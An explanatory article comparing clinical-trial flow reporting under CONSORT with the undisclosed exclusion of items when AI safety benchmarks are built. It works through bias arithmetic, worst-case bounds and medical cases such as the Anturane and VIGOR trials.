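# Reporting exclusions at each stage of building AI safety benchmarks and datasets

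## What participant-flow reporting is and how safety datasets lose items

Participant-flow reporting, which is standard in medical research, means publishing how many people entered a clinical trial, how many left at each stage, and why. These numbers usually appear in a flow diagram that runs from everyone the researchers considered to everyone in the final analysis. People often leave trials for reasons related to the treatment, so a result based only on those who stayed can mislead.

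Builders of AI safety benchmarks lose material too. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score many AI models, for instance on whether they refuse dangerous requests or warn of a hazard in a video. An item may be a prompt, a question with its answer, or a task for an AI agent. Builders nearly always start with more candidate items than they publish. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in code repositories, began with 1,296 prompts and kept 635. Some builders report both counts, while others report only the size of the final set.

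Attrition is any loss of participants or items between the start of a study and its final analysis. Exclusion is attrition by decision, where a person, a rule or a model removes the participant or item. Patients can also leave a study because they move house, fall ill or change their minds. Prompts are not lost in these ways, so nearly all the attrition in a dataset is exclusion.

### Why trials account for everyone they randomise

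In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants at random to either the treatment being tested or a comparison, often a placebo. With enough participants, this spreads age, severity of illness and unmeasured factors roughly evenly across the groups, so a later difference in outcomes is probably due to the treatment. That inference holds only for the groups as originally assigned, because once researchers remove participants, their choices also affect who is in each group.

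Schulz and Grimes (2002), writing in *The Lancet*, illustrate the problem of exclusions with a trial of antibiotics to prevent fever in women having an intrauterine device fitted. A quarter of the antibiotic group never take the pills. Excluding these women could bias the result, since they may have skipped the pills because they felt well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug has no effect and each group has 100 women and 20 fevers, with no fevers among the 25 women who skipped their pills. Counting everyone gives a fever rate of 20% in both groups, which correctly shows no effect. Dropping the 25 leaves 20 fevers among 75 women, or 27%, so the useless drug looks harmful. Moving them to the placebo group, on the grounds that they took no drug, widens the gap to 27% against 16%.

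The standard remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every randomised participant in the analysis and in their assigned group, whatever happened afterwards. Schulz and Grimes summarise it as "once randomised, always analysed as assigned". Real trials often fall short of this because participants lost to follow-up have no outcome to analyse. Schulz and Grimes also quote a rule of thumb that losing under 5% of participants probably does little harm, while losing over 20% may invalidate the result. They are more concerned about groups that lose participants at different rates.

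Researchers can exclude people before randomisation for any reason and the comparison stays fair, because those who remain are still assigned to groups at random. But the exclusions limit who the result applies to. A trial that admits only people under 60 gives a sound answer about people under 60, which may not hold for older people. Trialists say that such exclusions threaten external validity, whereas removing people after randomisation threatens internal validity, the soundness of the comparison.

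### The CONSORT flow diagram

CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, is the guideline that asks for the flow diagram. It first appeared in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which consists of a 30-item checklist and the diagram. CONSORT sets a minimum for what a trial report should contain, but it doesn't assess the quality of the trial itself. Journals that endorse CONSORT publish fuller reports, though the endorsement may not be the cause.

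The *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a template with four phases, starting with enrolment. The top box gives the number of people the researchers assessed for eligibility. A box to the side gives the number they excluded, split into people who did not meet the inclusion criteria, people who declined, and people excluded for other reasons. The number randomised appears below these boxes, and the diagram then divides into one column per group.

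Under allocation, each column gives the number of people randomly assigned to that group's intervention, the number who received it, and the number who did not, with reasons. Under follow-up, it gives the number lost before the researchers could measure the primary outcome (the main result the trial was designed to measure) and the number who discontinued the intervention, with reasons for both. The analysis box at the bottom gives the number analysed for the primary outcome and the number excluded from that analysis, with reasons.

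The diagram is based on two checklist items. Item 22a covers the number of participants in each group who were randomly assigned, received the intended intervention, and were included in the analysis of the primary outcome. Item 22b covers each group's losses and exclusions after randomisation, and the reasons for them. According to a companion guide from the same group, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), "protocol deviation" is not a sufficient reason, and the report should state what the deviation was. The guide also distinguishes loss to follow-up, which researchers often cannot avoid, from exclusions they chose to make. Under item 21b, it calls for an exact definition of who is in each analysis instead of loose labels such as "modified intention-to-treat".

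The requirements are looser at the top of the diagram. Authors should report the number assessed for eligibility if they have it, since that count affects only external validity. This makes sense for trials but would suit datasets badly, because a dataset loses most of its items at that stage.

Each number in a flow diagram should equal the one above it minus the exclusions, so readers can check the diagram against the text. *Matters arising*, a published letter, makes this check on a small trial of clot-dissolving treatment. Of the 14 patients randomly assigned to one group, the trial's figure showed one excluded and 13 analysed, while the main text described two excluded and 12 analysed. The letter also questions the exclusion of a patient in the other group who had severe chest pain during treatment, which the treatment itself may have caused.

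### How a safety benchmark loses items

Benchmarks have no standard flow diagram, but the stages are similar across projects. The order varies, and some projects skip or repeat a few stages.

| Stage | Who or what decides | What typically goes |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing or generating candidates | The builders, through their choice of sources; the model that writes drafts | Surplus drafts; material from sources nobody searched |
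| Removing duplicates | A similarity rule with a threshold | Near-copies, lightly edited attack templates |
| Automatic quality filters | Rules on length and language; judge models | Empty, very short, very long, non-English or ambiguous items |
| Human annotation | Reviewers, by vote or consensus | Implausible, mislabelled or disputed items |
| Difficulty filtering | The scores of one or more reference models | Items that are too easy, sometimes borderline ones |
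| Withholding hazardous items | The builders, on security grounds | Operational detail, from the public release only |
| Final split | A random or stratified draw | Items set aside for other uses |
| Run time | A provider's filter, a technical error, the scoring rules | Blocked, failed or unscorable answers |

A dataset's candidate pool is already the result of selection. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, pooled prompts from seven public collections and so inherited the exclusions made in building them. Other projects write new items. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote all 542 prompts in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a biological-risk benchmark. For *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which measures how well models refuse harmful requests, a language model drafts eight prompts per risk category, and a human may pick the best five. If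 nobody does, the first five are kept and the last three are dropped because of their order.

Duplicate removal is mostly routine. Without it, as *Chain of Risk* points out, one attack template with small edits could count many times. But the similarity threshold affects which prompts are lost. *Beyond the Payload* divided the number of distinct words two prompts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and dropped any prompt that scored above 0.90 against one already kept. Two prompts of 20 distinct words each that differ in one word share 19 of 21 words and score 0.905, so this rule drops the later one. In safety data, that one word may separate a dangerous request from a harmless one, and the order of the file determines which is kept.

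Automatic filters use cruder features. *Chain of Risk* drops prompts that are empty, non-English, extremely short or excessively long, partly because extreme lengths make automatic scoring unreliable. Filtering by language changes the make-up of the set, which is called a composition shift, and some models score differently afterwards. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a safety score of 0.65 on English prompts and 0.53 across all four languages, though several other models' scores barely changed. Models can also act as the filter. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps an example only if three judge models all accept its label, which removes ambiguous examples as well as mislabelled ones.

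Human reviewers then throw out items they find wrong or unconvincing. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports removing queries that were medically implausible, low-risk, duplicated, overly explicit or poorly framed. Overly explicit requests are probably the easiest to refuse, so cutting them is likely to make models look less safe. Voting rules differ between datasets. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of image generators, required approval from four of five reviewers. *PaSBench-Video* (2026), which tests whether models warn of accidents, used two reviewers and brought in a third when they disagreed. Its 536 eligible hazard clips fell to 495 after deduplication and a final selection, then to 481 when the team dropped 13 low-confidence clips and one other.

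Human reviewers often see only the items that a model has passed to them. *AICompanionBench* (2026) added 700 conversations to its human review queue because at least five models had flagged them as unsafe. Harm that models overlook is less likely to reach such a queue. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark on robots and physical risk, had both human experts and a model check its annotations. The experts and the model agreed that 1,545 of 1,697 annotations were correct. Experts re-examined the other 152, and the benchmark dropped 65 items, which made up 4.8% of one item type and 1.8% of the other.

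Difficulty filtering selects items by how reference models rate them or perform on them. *DDOR* (2026) studies overrefusal, the tendency of models to refuse harmless requests. Several models rate each prompt for harm, and the prompt stays only if the mean rating lies between a lower and an upper limit. This removes prompts that are obviously innocent and those on the edge of real harm. Builders can also filter whole benchmarks by model performance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reviewed more than forty benchmarks and rejected several because a screening model already did too well, scoring 96% on one and 95.8% on another. This was the most common reason for rejection. The rule is sensible for a study that needs room for humans to improve on AI, but a reader who took the surviving benchmarks as typical would underestimate how well the models perform.

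Withheld items still count toward the score, so outsiders can read the totals but cannot inspect the material behind them. *BioDisclose* (2026) plans to release its biomedical scenarios with specific agents and procedures replaced by placeholders. Marshall and colleagues propose tiers of access, with extra vetting for anyone who wants the 249 most dangerous prompts. The final split of a dataset is usually more straightforward. *Chain of Risk*, for example, divided about 43,000 prompts into 41,000 for developing its method and 2,000 for testing it.

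The last losses come when researchers run a model on the finished benchmark. Companies often put safety filters around their models, and a filter may block a prompt before it reaches the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* scores a blocked prompt as perfectly safe. Filters blocked every attack prompt meant for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so both scored 1.00 without producing an answer. A trial's flow diagram would show these as two groups in which nobody received the allocated intervention. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, also includes blocked answers in its results, counting them as refusals. *PentestEval* (2025), which measures skill at breaking into computer systems, had six refusals in 648 runs. It reran those six and left the refusals out of the score, but they were too few to affect it much.

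Whether refusals count in an average can change a ranking. Zhu and colleagues rate the harm in generated images from 1 to 5 and average over the images a model produced, so a refusal gets no rating. GPT Image 2 scores worst, at 4.93, but it also refuses most often, on 5.38% of prompts. If every refusal were rated 1, its average would fall to about 4.72, below the 4.77 that GPT Image 1.5 would then have. Both averages are legitimate, and they differ only in the denominator, the number of items averaged. The first describes the images people get, while the second also reflects the requests that were refused.

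Most of these removals resemble a trial's exclusions before randomisation. Researchers remove the items before running the models under test, so every model is tested on the same set and the comparison stays fair, even if the set represents the original danger less well. Difficulty filtering can be an exception, because if a reference model used for filtering is later tested, the items were chosen partly because that model failed them. Run-time exclusion is always an exception, because different models can lose different items, much as the groups in a trial can lose different people after randomisation.

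### Excluding, excluding badly, and not saying so

Excluding items can be justified. *Plan-Bench* (2026), which tests planning ability rather than safety, discarded 1,881 of its 2,580 candidates for reasons such as wrong reference answers and near-identical scenes. Keeping items with wrong answers would have made the benchmark larger but no better. In medicine, *Post-randomisation exclusions* (Fergusson, Aaron and colleagues, 2002) allows researchers to remove patients who entered a trial by mistake, even after randomisation, provided that an independent committee reviews every patient without knowing their treatment or outcome and relies only on information from before randomisation.

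By those conditions, an exclusion rule is bad if it lets the result influence who stays in the study. For example, a benchmark builder might drop the items that one favoured model fails. Publishing the rule would not fix it, but would at least let readers discount the score.

Failing to report exclusions is a separate problem from using a bad exclusion rule, and it can happen even when the rule is good. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* (Rehman, Ferrand and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of an antibiotic for young people with HIV and lung disease, in which 11 of 347 participants turned out not to meet the entry criteria. The investigators kept them in, reported that they had done so, and published the analysis with and without them. The drug showed no clear benefit in either analysis, and readers who disagree with the decision can see the alternative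 result. *Plan-Bench* likewise reports its removals by reason and compares the mix of categories before and after.

Readers tend to assume that a trial had no exclusions if its report mentions none, and to trust it more, even though such trials were methodologically weaker than those that reported some. Schulz and Grimes call this the "exclusion paradox". A benchmark paper that gives only its final item count may gain the same undeserved trust.

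A flow diagram for datasets would address unreported exclusions by showing how many items were removed at each stage and why. It would not fix a bad exclusion rule or restore the removed items. Its value depends on how often the missing counts and reasons would change what readers conclude from a safety benchmark, and on whether requiring dataset builders to report them would work in practice.

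## How selective removal changes a result

The effect of an exclusion on a result depends on how much the builders removed and how differently the removed items would have scored from the ones they kept. A flow record shows the amount removed. Readers usually don't know how the removed items would have scored, but they can use simple arithmetic to calculate a limit on how wrong the published figure can be.

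### The size of the error

Suppose builders remove a share f of a candidate pool and then test a model on what remains. Let p_K be the rate of harmful answers on the kept items, and p_R the rate the same model would have had on the removed ones. The rate over the whole pool, p, is a weighted average of the two:

p = (1 − f) × p_K + f × p_R

The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits up missing data in the same way. Subtracting p from p_K gives the error in treating the kept items as if they were the whole pool:

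p_K − p = f × (p_K − p_R)

In the antibiotic example from the previous section, 25% of the women skipped their pills, and none of them had fevers. The fever rate among the rest was 26.7%, so leaving out the women who skipped their pills gave an error of 0.25 × 26.7, or 6.7 points. The equation also works for averages, such as mean harm ratings.

Because the error is a product, it is small when either factor is small. Removing half the pool does not change the rate if the removed half would have scored the same as the rest. Removing 2% of the pool cannot change the rate by more than 2 points, however unusual those items are. This gives some support to the trialists' rule of thumb about losses under 5% and over 20%, since the largest possible error is under 5 points in the first case and over 20 in the second.

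Comparisons between models can be misleading even when the same items are removed for every model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* removed overly explicit requests, among other things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such requests make up a fifth of a pool, and that model A never answers them harmfully while model B does so 60% of the time. Both models answer the remaining requests harmfully 25% of the time, so they tie on the kept items. That result is accurate for those items, but it leaves out the models' main difference, which is how they respond to overly explicit requests. Over the whole pool, the rates are 20% for A and 32% for B.

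The errors above are relative to the rate on the full candidate pool. If the removed items were duplicates or were labeled with wrong answers, the rate on the kept items may be the better standard.

### Random loss and outcome-related loss

If builders discard items at random, the kept and removed items have the same rate on average, so the error averages zero, but the result is less precise. A model with a true harmful rate of 20% will score within about 2.5 points of that rate on 95% of random sets of 1,000 items. If builders randomly discard half of the items, that margin grows to about 3.5 points.

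If the removal of items is related to how the model would have responded to them, the result is biased, and a larger benchmark does not reduce the bias. Suppose builders discard a fifth of the candidate items, and the model would have handled all of them safely. If the true rate of unsafe responses is 20%, the rate on the kept items is 25%. With 1,000 candidates, the margin of error would be about 3 points. With 100,000, it would be about 0.3 points, so the published figure would look much more reliable but still be 5 points too high. Manski calls this an identification problem, meaning one that more data of the same kind cannot solve.

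A removal can be related to the outcome even when nobody has looked at the outcome. Filters on length or language can cause this, as can technical failures. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), language models judged answers from AI dental hygiene coaches. One judge, a Qwen model, failed to return 54 of 8,400 scores, which is only 0.6% but left 4.4% of the answers with at least one score missing. The gaps were not random. Of the 25 missing scores for following instructions, 19 were for answers written by a Qwen model, and another judge's gaps clustered in longer prompts. Rerunning the failed items on the locally run judges produced the same gaps.

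Questions can also drop out of the results because their content is sensitive, which is a particular problem for safety tests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese language model, describes a judge model that refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever answer it was shown. The averages for that category therefore covered only four questions, which the original report did not mention. The same refusals affected all eight of the project's earlier results files for that test.

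### What a disclosed count makes possible

Readers who know how many outcomes are missing can work out the best and worst cases. Suppose a model answers 1,400 benchmark items. The scoring program cannot score 70 of the answers, and it marks 266 of the other 1,330 as harmful. The published rate might be 266 out of 1,330, or 20.0%. If none of the 70 unscored answers was harmful, the rate over all items is 266 out of 1,400, or 19.0%. If all 70 were harmful, the rate is 336 out of 1,400, or 24.0%.

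These two figures are worst-case bounds. Manski shows that the distance between them always equals the missing share, here 5 percentage points. The published 20.0% is closer to the lower bound because including the missing data could raise a low observed rate by more than it could reduce it.

The bounds settle only some comparisons. A second model that scores 30% with no missing answers is certainly worse on these items. One that scores 22%, also with none missing, could be better or worse, but a reader who saw only "20%" and "22%" would not know that the order was in doubt. When both models have missing answers, the range of possible gaps between their scores is as wide as the two missing shares added together.

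On a small test, the bounds can be wide. The Manacá model averaged 9.00 out of 10 on the four safety questions that the judge scored. With the lowest possible mark on the other two questions, its six-question average would be 6.3, and with the highest it would be 9.3.

*AMEL* (2026) applies the method to a larger experiment on whether earlier turns in a conversation sway a model's yes-or-no judgements. The scoring program could not find a yes or no in 5,965 of 84,088 answers (7.09%). About two-thirds of these came from two of the twelve models, which tended to hedge with phrases such as "This depends on". The missing share also varied with the condition, from 9.71% when there was no earlier conversation to 6.29% when the earlier judgements were mostly "no". The headline effect was −0.17 standard deviations. Filling in every missing answer to shrink the effect gave −0.025, and filling them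 in to enlarge it gave −0.32. The direction of the effect is therefore the same under any assumption about the missing answers, but its size could range from negligible to nearly double the published figure. *AMEL* notes that both extremes are unlikely, because all the missing answers would have to push the result the same way.

Statisticians have long complained that such bounds are too wide. Manski recounts that William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954 and later judged the resulting values too large to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero. But treatment effects are an extreme case, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared on the treatment they did not get, so much of the data is always missing. The objection is much weaker for a benchmark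 missing 5% of its scores.

The usual alternative is to assume that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones. Benchmark developers make this assumption when they drop unscored answers without comment. Manski argues that it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and the clustered gaps in the dental coaching and Manacá evaluations suggest it is not very credible for model judges either.

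When a report states the reason for each loss, readers can treat some losses as unrelated to the result and leave the rest as unknown. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studied the prevalence of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing through careless data collection or because people had moved away. Treating those losses as unrelated to HIV status narrowed the bounds. In the example of 1,400 items, suppose that 40 of the 70 unscored answers were lost to a server failure unrelated to their content. Setting those 40 aside leaves 1,360 items with 30 unknown, and the range shrinks from 19.0–24.0% to 19.6–21.8%. A reader could still dispute this, for instance if the server tended to fail on long answers, but only because the report gave the reason.

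### How difficulty filtering collects wrong answer keys

An answer key is the answer that a scoring program treats as correct. Difficulty filtering tends to keep items with wrong keys, because a model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong, which makes the item look hard.

Suppose 500 questions in a pool of 10,000 (5%) have wrong answer keys. The reference model matches 80% of the correct keys and none of the wrong ones, so it is marked wrong on 1,900 questions with correct keys and all 500 with wrong keys. If the builders keep only these 2,400 questions, 20.8% of the benchmark has wrong keys, about four times the original share. A flawless model could score no higher than 79.2%, and the shortfall would look like room for improvement.

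Better reference models make the problem worse, because they fail fewer of the sound questions:

| Correct keys matched by the reference model | Questions kept out of 10,000 | Share of kept questions with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,250 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 2,400 | 20.8% |
| 95% | 975 | 51.3% |
| 99% | 595 | 84.0% |

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured the effect of keeping only the images that classifiers get wrong, using ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Human annotators had already rechecked its 50,000 validation images and judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong. One classifier got about a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those had wrong labels. All 66 classifiers in the main group failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those had wrong labels. Most of the rest showed several objects. Only 11% of the 1,892 were clearly labelled pictures of a single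 object, which is the kind of image such a filter is meant to find.

The assumption that a model never matches a wrong key is too strong for images. The typical ImageNet classifier in Guo's study failed on only 53% of the wrongly labelled images and agreed with the wrong label on the rest. Using that 53% in the example lowers the share of wrong keys after filtering from 20.8% to 12.2%, which is still more than double the share in the pool. Strict filters also differ in how much they concentrate errors. Guo reran a published filter that lets the classifier choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Given how few images survived, Guo's fitted curve predicted that 60.4% of them would have wrong labels, but the actual share was 24.1%. Limiting the classes had removed many more images regardless of whether their labels were correct.

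Filters of this kind are also common in text benchmarks. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, rejected questions that leading models could already answer, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found faulty reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions from the finished benchmark. Other defects can also be concentrated among the questions that models fail. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of finance exam questions, has 188 questions that all 17 tested models failed, and 141 of them lacked some of the context needed to answer.

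The same thing could happen in a safety benchmark if its builders collect prompts labelled harmless and keep only those that a cautious model refuses. Any dangerous prompt mislabelled as harmless will probably stay in the benchmark, and models that rightly refuse it will lose marks for overrefusal.

Disclosed counts also help readers calculate the largest possible share of wrong answer keys after filtering. This maximum is the share of wrong keys in the pool divided by the share of items kept. If builders report that 2,400 of 10,000 candidates were kept, and estimate from a random sample that 5% of the pool has wrong keys, the ceiling is 20.8% (5% divided by 24%).

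### Why filtering on one model is unfair to it

Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 100 of their 200 failures are on the same questions. If a benchmark's builders keep only the questions that A failed, A scores zero and B scores 50%. If they filter on B instead, the scores swap. The models are equally accurate on the full set, but whichever one is used for filtering looks much worse on the questions that remain.

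The reference model may still score slightly above zero when tested again, because models can give different answers to the same question. Phan and colleagues saw this with the models they had used as filters. Some of the original failures were due to chance, so a slightly higher score on a second attempt does not mean the model has improved.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of filter matters, using 18 language models and four English datasets. They trained simple classifiers on a reference model's internal representation of each item and discarded the items that the classifiers got right most easily. They compared each model's rank on the full dataset with its rank when the same underlying model was used as the reference for filtering. Almost every model fell, typically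 by several places, and none rose.

The rest of the ranking also changed with the filter, though some of this was probably noise. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. When scores are that close together, a few items can change the order. Stronger filters also kept more items on which the human annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a varied group of models might spread the disadvantage more evenly, but they do not expect it to solve the problem with disputed labels.

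There is some evidence, however, that questions one model fails are also harder for other models. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models describe data over time, built a hard subset from questions that one Qwen model had failed. Five other models all scored lower on this subset than on a sample of questions the Qwen model had answered correctly. But some models were affected much more than others, with drops ranging from 5 to 29 points, and the ranking changed. InternVL 2.5 came first on the easier sample with 72% and last on the hard subset with 43%. The five scores on the hard subset were within six points of each other, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

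### A simulation of biased removal

Removing even a few data points can make an effect appear where none exists if they are chosen by their outcomes. *Where Have All the Rodents Gone?* (Holman, Piper and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with simulated animal experiments, alongside a survey of published studies. Each simulated experiment compared eight treated animals with eight controls, and the researchers ran every scenario 10,000 times. They removed up to three of the 16 animals, either at random or by choosing those whose results most weakened the expected effect.

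In the main scenario the treatment did nothing. With all 16 animals, 5% of the experiments still produced a statistically significant difference, which is the false-positive rate expected from the usual test. Losing animals at random left that rate unchanged. Removing the three animals with the most unfavourable results raised it to 23%.

Removing outliers, meaning animals with extreme values, could distort results even more. When the researchers dropped an extreme low value from one group and an extreme high value from the other, in the directions that favoured the treatment, the false positive rate rose from 4.7% to 46%. Most samples contain no such pair, so this is not the average effect. It is still alarming, because discarding outliers is common in laboratories and can seem like routine data cleaning.

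Holman and colleagues also simulated treatments that worked. When the true effect was 0.875 standard deviations, a typical size in published animal research, 37% of the full experiments detected it. Randomly losing three animals lowered the detection rate to 27%. Biased removal of three raised it to about 80%, but the average estimate among significant experiments was then 2.17, about two and a half times the true effect. That average was 1.52 even without any removal, because an experiment this small reaches significance only when chance exaggerates the effect.

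Larger samples helped only when the number of animals removed stayed the same. With groups of 12 to 30 animals, removing three unfavourable ones produced fewer false positives as the groups grew. When the researchers removed a constant 20% of the animals, they still overestimated the effect in larger groups. This agrees with the bias equation, where the size of the error depends on the share removed, not the number. Three animals are 19% of a sample of 16 but 5% of a sample of 60.

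The simulation is close to a worst case, since the removals were chosen to make the difference between the groups as large as possible. Benchmark builders who filter their items before testing any model cannot choose removals this way. Researchers who have already seen the scores when they decide which failed runs or odd answers to drop are much closer to the situation Holman and colleagues simulated.

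### The outcomes of removed items

Counts give the fraction of candidates removed, f, but not the rate of harmful answers among the removed items, p_R. Suppose a benchmark's builders report that they removed 1,000 of 5,000 candidates, and a model gives harmful answers to 20% of the kept items. The rate over all 5,000 candidates depends on which items they removed. If they removed exact copies spread evenly across the pool, the rate is also 20%. If they removed requests so blatant that the model would have refused every one, it is 16%. If the model would have answered all of the removed requests harmfully, it is 36%.

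This matters more when builders remove more items. *Beyond the Payload* removed 51% of its candidate prompts, so the worst-case bounds on any rate over its original pool are 51 percentage points apart. Stated reasons for the removals can narrow that range, but only as far as readers accept them. To find the rate among the removed items, someone has to run models on them or on a random sample of them. This is still possible if the builders kept copies, whereas clinical trial researchers usually cannot measure outcomes for patients they have lost contact with.

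## Medical trials whose findings turned on who was left out

Readers of a trial report can rarely find out what happened to the patients it leaves out. In three studies, outsiders later obtained the missing data and could see how much it changed the result. One study tested a heart drug in the 1970s, another compared two painkillers, and the third followed people through successive treatments for depression. All three became well known because the omissions seemed serious, so they cannot show how common such omissions are or how far exclusions shift results on average. But the surviving records are detailed enough to judge whether a flow diagram would have revealed the problem.

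### The Anturane Reinfarction Trial

In September 1975 the drug company Ciba-Geigy began testing whether sulfinpyrazone, sold as Anturane, prevented deaths after a heart attack. The drug lowers uric acid and acts on platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. More than 1,500 patients took either sulfinpyrazone or a placebo, starting 25 to 35 days after their heart attack.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published interim results in February 1978, in which the cardiac death rate was 48.5% lower on the drug. It published the final report in January 1980, with a supportive editorial. By then an advisory committee had recommended that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve the drug for preventing sudden death in the first six months after a heart attack. The FDA refused in April 1980, and Temple and Pledger, two of its staff, published a critique that December. This account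 and its figures come from *Data Quality*, a set of lecture slides by Temple (2018), who was a party to the dispute.

The final report listed 62 cardiac deaths on placebo and 43 on sulfinpyrazone. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. But these counts left out nine patients, eight on the drug and one on placebo, whom the investigators had ruled ineligible after they died. A seven-day rule also excluded deaths in the first week of treatment and deaths more than a week after a patient stopped treatment.

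| Deaths counted | Placebo | Sulfinpyrazone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As presented in the final report | 62 | 43 | 0.058 |
| Adding the nine patients ruled ineligible after death | 63 | 51 | above 0.2 |
| Also adding deaths in the first week of treatment | 69 | 55 | 0.2 |
| Also adding deaths more than a week after stopping | 82 | 65 | 0.162 |

The nine patients account for most of the change. Restoring them cuts the apparent reduction in deaths from 31% to 19%, and restoring everyone else as well leaves it at 21%. They were fewer than 1% of the people in the trial, well below the 5% loss that is probably harmless under the trialists' rule of thumb. The rule fails here because deaths were rare. With about 750 patients in each group, eight deaths change a group's death rate by roughly one percentage point, and the whole reported benefit was about 2.5 points. A safety test that models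 seldom fail would be just as sensitive to a few missing failures.

The investigators discovered only after the deaths that three of the nine excluded patients had not been taking their pills. The other six had another illness, had entered the trial too late after their heart attack, or were otherwise ineligible. Temple calls the removals "to be blunt, ridiculous". He objects mainly to the timing. Looking for entry errors among patients who have died is risky because survivors with the same errors may never get the same scrutiny.

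In an earlier heart trial, the Coronary Drug Project, patients who took their pills regularly survived better than those who didn't, even when the pills were placebos. Excluding patients who skipped their pills can therefore also remove more of those at higher risk, much as excluding people who skipped the antibiotic in Schulz and Grimes's example would remove more of those who felt well.

The investigators left some patients out because they expected sulfinpyrazone to have no effect on platelets until patients had taken it for seven days, and none once they had been off it for seven days. Deaths outside that window would therefore be weak evidence about the drug. Defenders of the design also argued that ineligible patients and those who don't take the treatment properly dilute its effect, so leaving them out shows more accurately what the treatment can do. This argument works only if the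 removals are unrelated to the outcome. If each of the nine deaths had been equally likely to come from either group, a split of at least eight to one in the drug's favour would happen about 2% of the time.

Nobody has established who made the decisions. An operating committee first reviewed the deaths, and Temple could not find out whether its members knew which treatment each patient had received. An analyst who might have explained what happened died in a car accident while the FDA was investigating. Disclosure was also incomplete. The final report listed the three patients who had not taken their pills as "non-analyzable", but the 1978 report did not mention the exclusion, although one of the three had already died by then.

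The claim about sudden death had a different weakness, in how deaths were classified. For the first six months, the investigators reported 24 sudden deaths on placebo and 6 on sulfinpyrazone. The FDA became suspicious when the National Institutes of Health mentioned that one patient's cause of death had changed. The company's first submission had omitted the forms describing each death, so an FDA reviewer demanded the handwritten originals. After Temple audited about half the deaths, the count became 18 on placebo and 11 on sulfinpyrazone.

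Two of the cases Temple compared were nearly identical. A patient on the drug died 26 days after a second heart attack, and the investigators attributed the death to that attack. A patient on placebo died 20 days after a second heart attack, but they called it a sudden death. Temple worked alone and knew which treatment each patient had received, so his own judgements could also have been biased. He concluded that the classification was unreliable and did not try to replace it.

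A modern flow diagram would have exposed only part of this. It would have shown that patients left the analysis after randomisation because they were ineligible, which might have prompted questions. It would not have shown that the nine were dead, because the CONSORT template doesn't include what happened to patients before they were excluded, or that other deaths had been reclassified, because those patients stayed in the analysis. To see the eight-to-one split, a reader would need to know how many of the excluded patients had died before the investigators excluded them. For a benchmark, the equivalent information is whether the builders removed an item before or after seeing how models scored on it.

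### VIGOR

The VIGOR trial compared Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older drug, naproxen, in people with rheumatoid arthritis. Its main purpose was to compare harm to the stomach and gut, but the researchers also recorded heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Five years later, the journal's editors warned readers in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the heart attack data were incomplete.

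The article had reported heart attacks only as percentages. The editors published the counts, 17 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, which give a relative risk of 4.25. Three more patients on rofecoxib had also had heart attacks, and including them raises the count to 20 against 4 and the relative risk to 5.00. Both estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 1.39 to 17.37 and 1.68 to 20.13. The article had also described the difference as a reduction in risk from naproxen, whereas the editors presented it as an increase from rofecoxib.

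The three missing heart attacks mattered more to a secondary conclusion of the paper, that the risk differed between patients who had a medical reason to take aspirin and those who did not. In the first group, there were eight heart attacks on rofecoxib and none on naproxen, with or without the missing data. In the second group, there were 9 against 4 in the submitted data and 12 against 4 in the full data, which raised the relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00. Curfman and colleagues call the original contrast misleading. Even before the correction, the confidence interval for the second group ran from 0.63 to 10.02, so the submitted data did not rule out a large increase in risk for those patients.

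In a statement quoted by the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, Merck said in its defence that the heart attacks came "after the pre-specified cut-off date" and so fell outside the primary analysis. It also maintained that they "did not materially change any of the conclusions of the article", according to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*. Fixing a cut-off in advance is ordinary good practice because it stops researchers from choosing a favourable moment to stop counting.

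The figures partly support Merck on the size of the effect. The editors' first table stops at February 10, 2000, and their second adds about 383 person-years of follow-up in each group (one person-year is one patient followed for a year). In that added time, patients on rofecoxib had 0.8 heart attacks per 100 person-years, against 0.7 before the cut-off, so the later events fit the earlier pattern. The relative risk rose mainly because nobody on naproxen had a heart attack in the added period, which is unsurprising because fewer than one would be expected.

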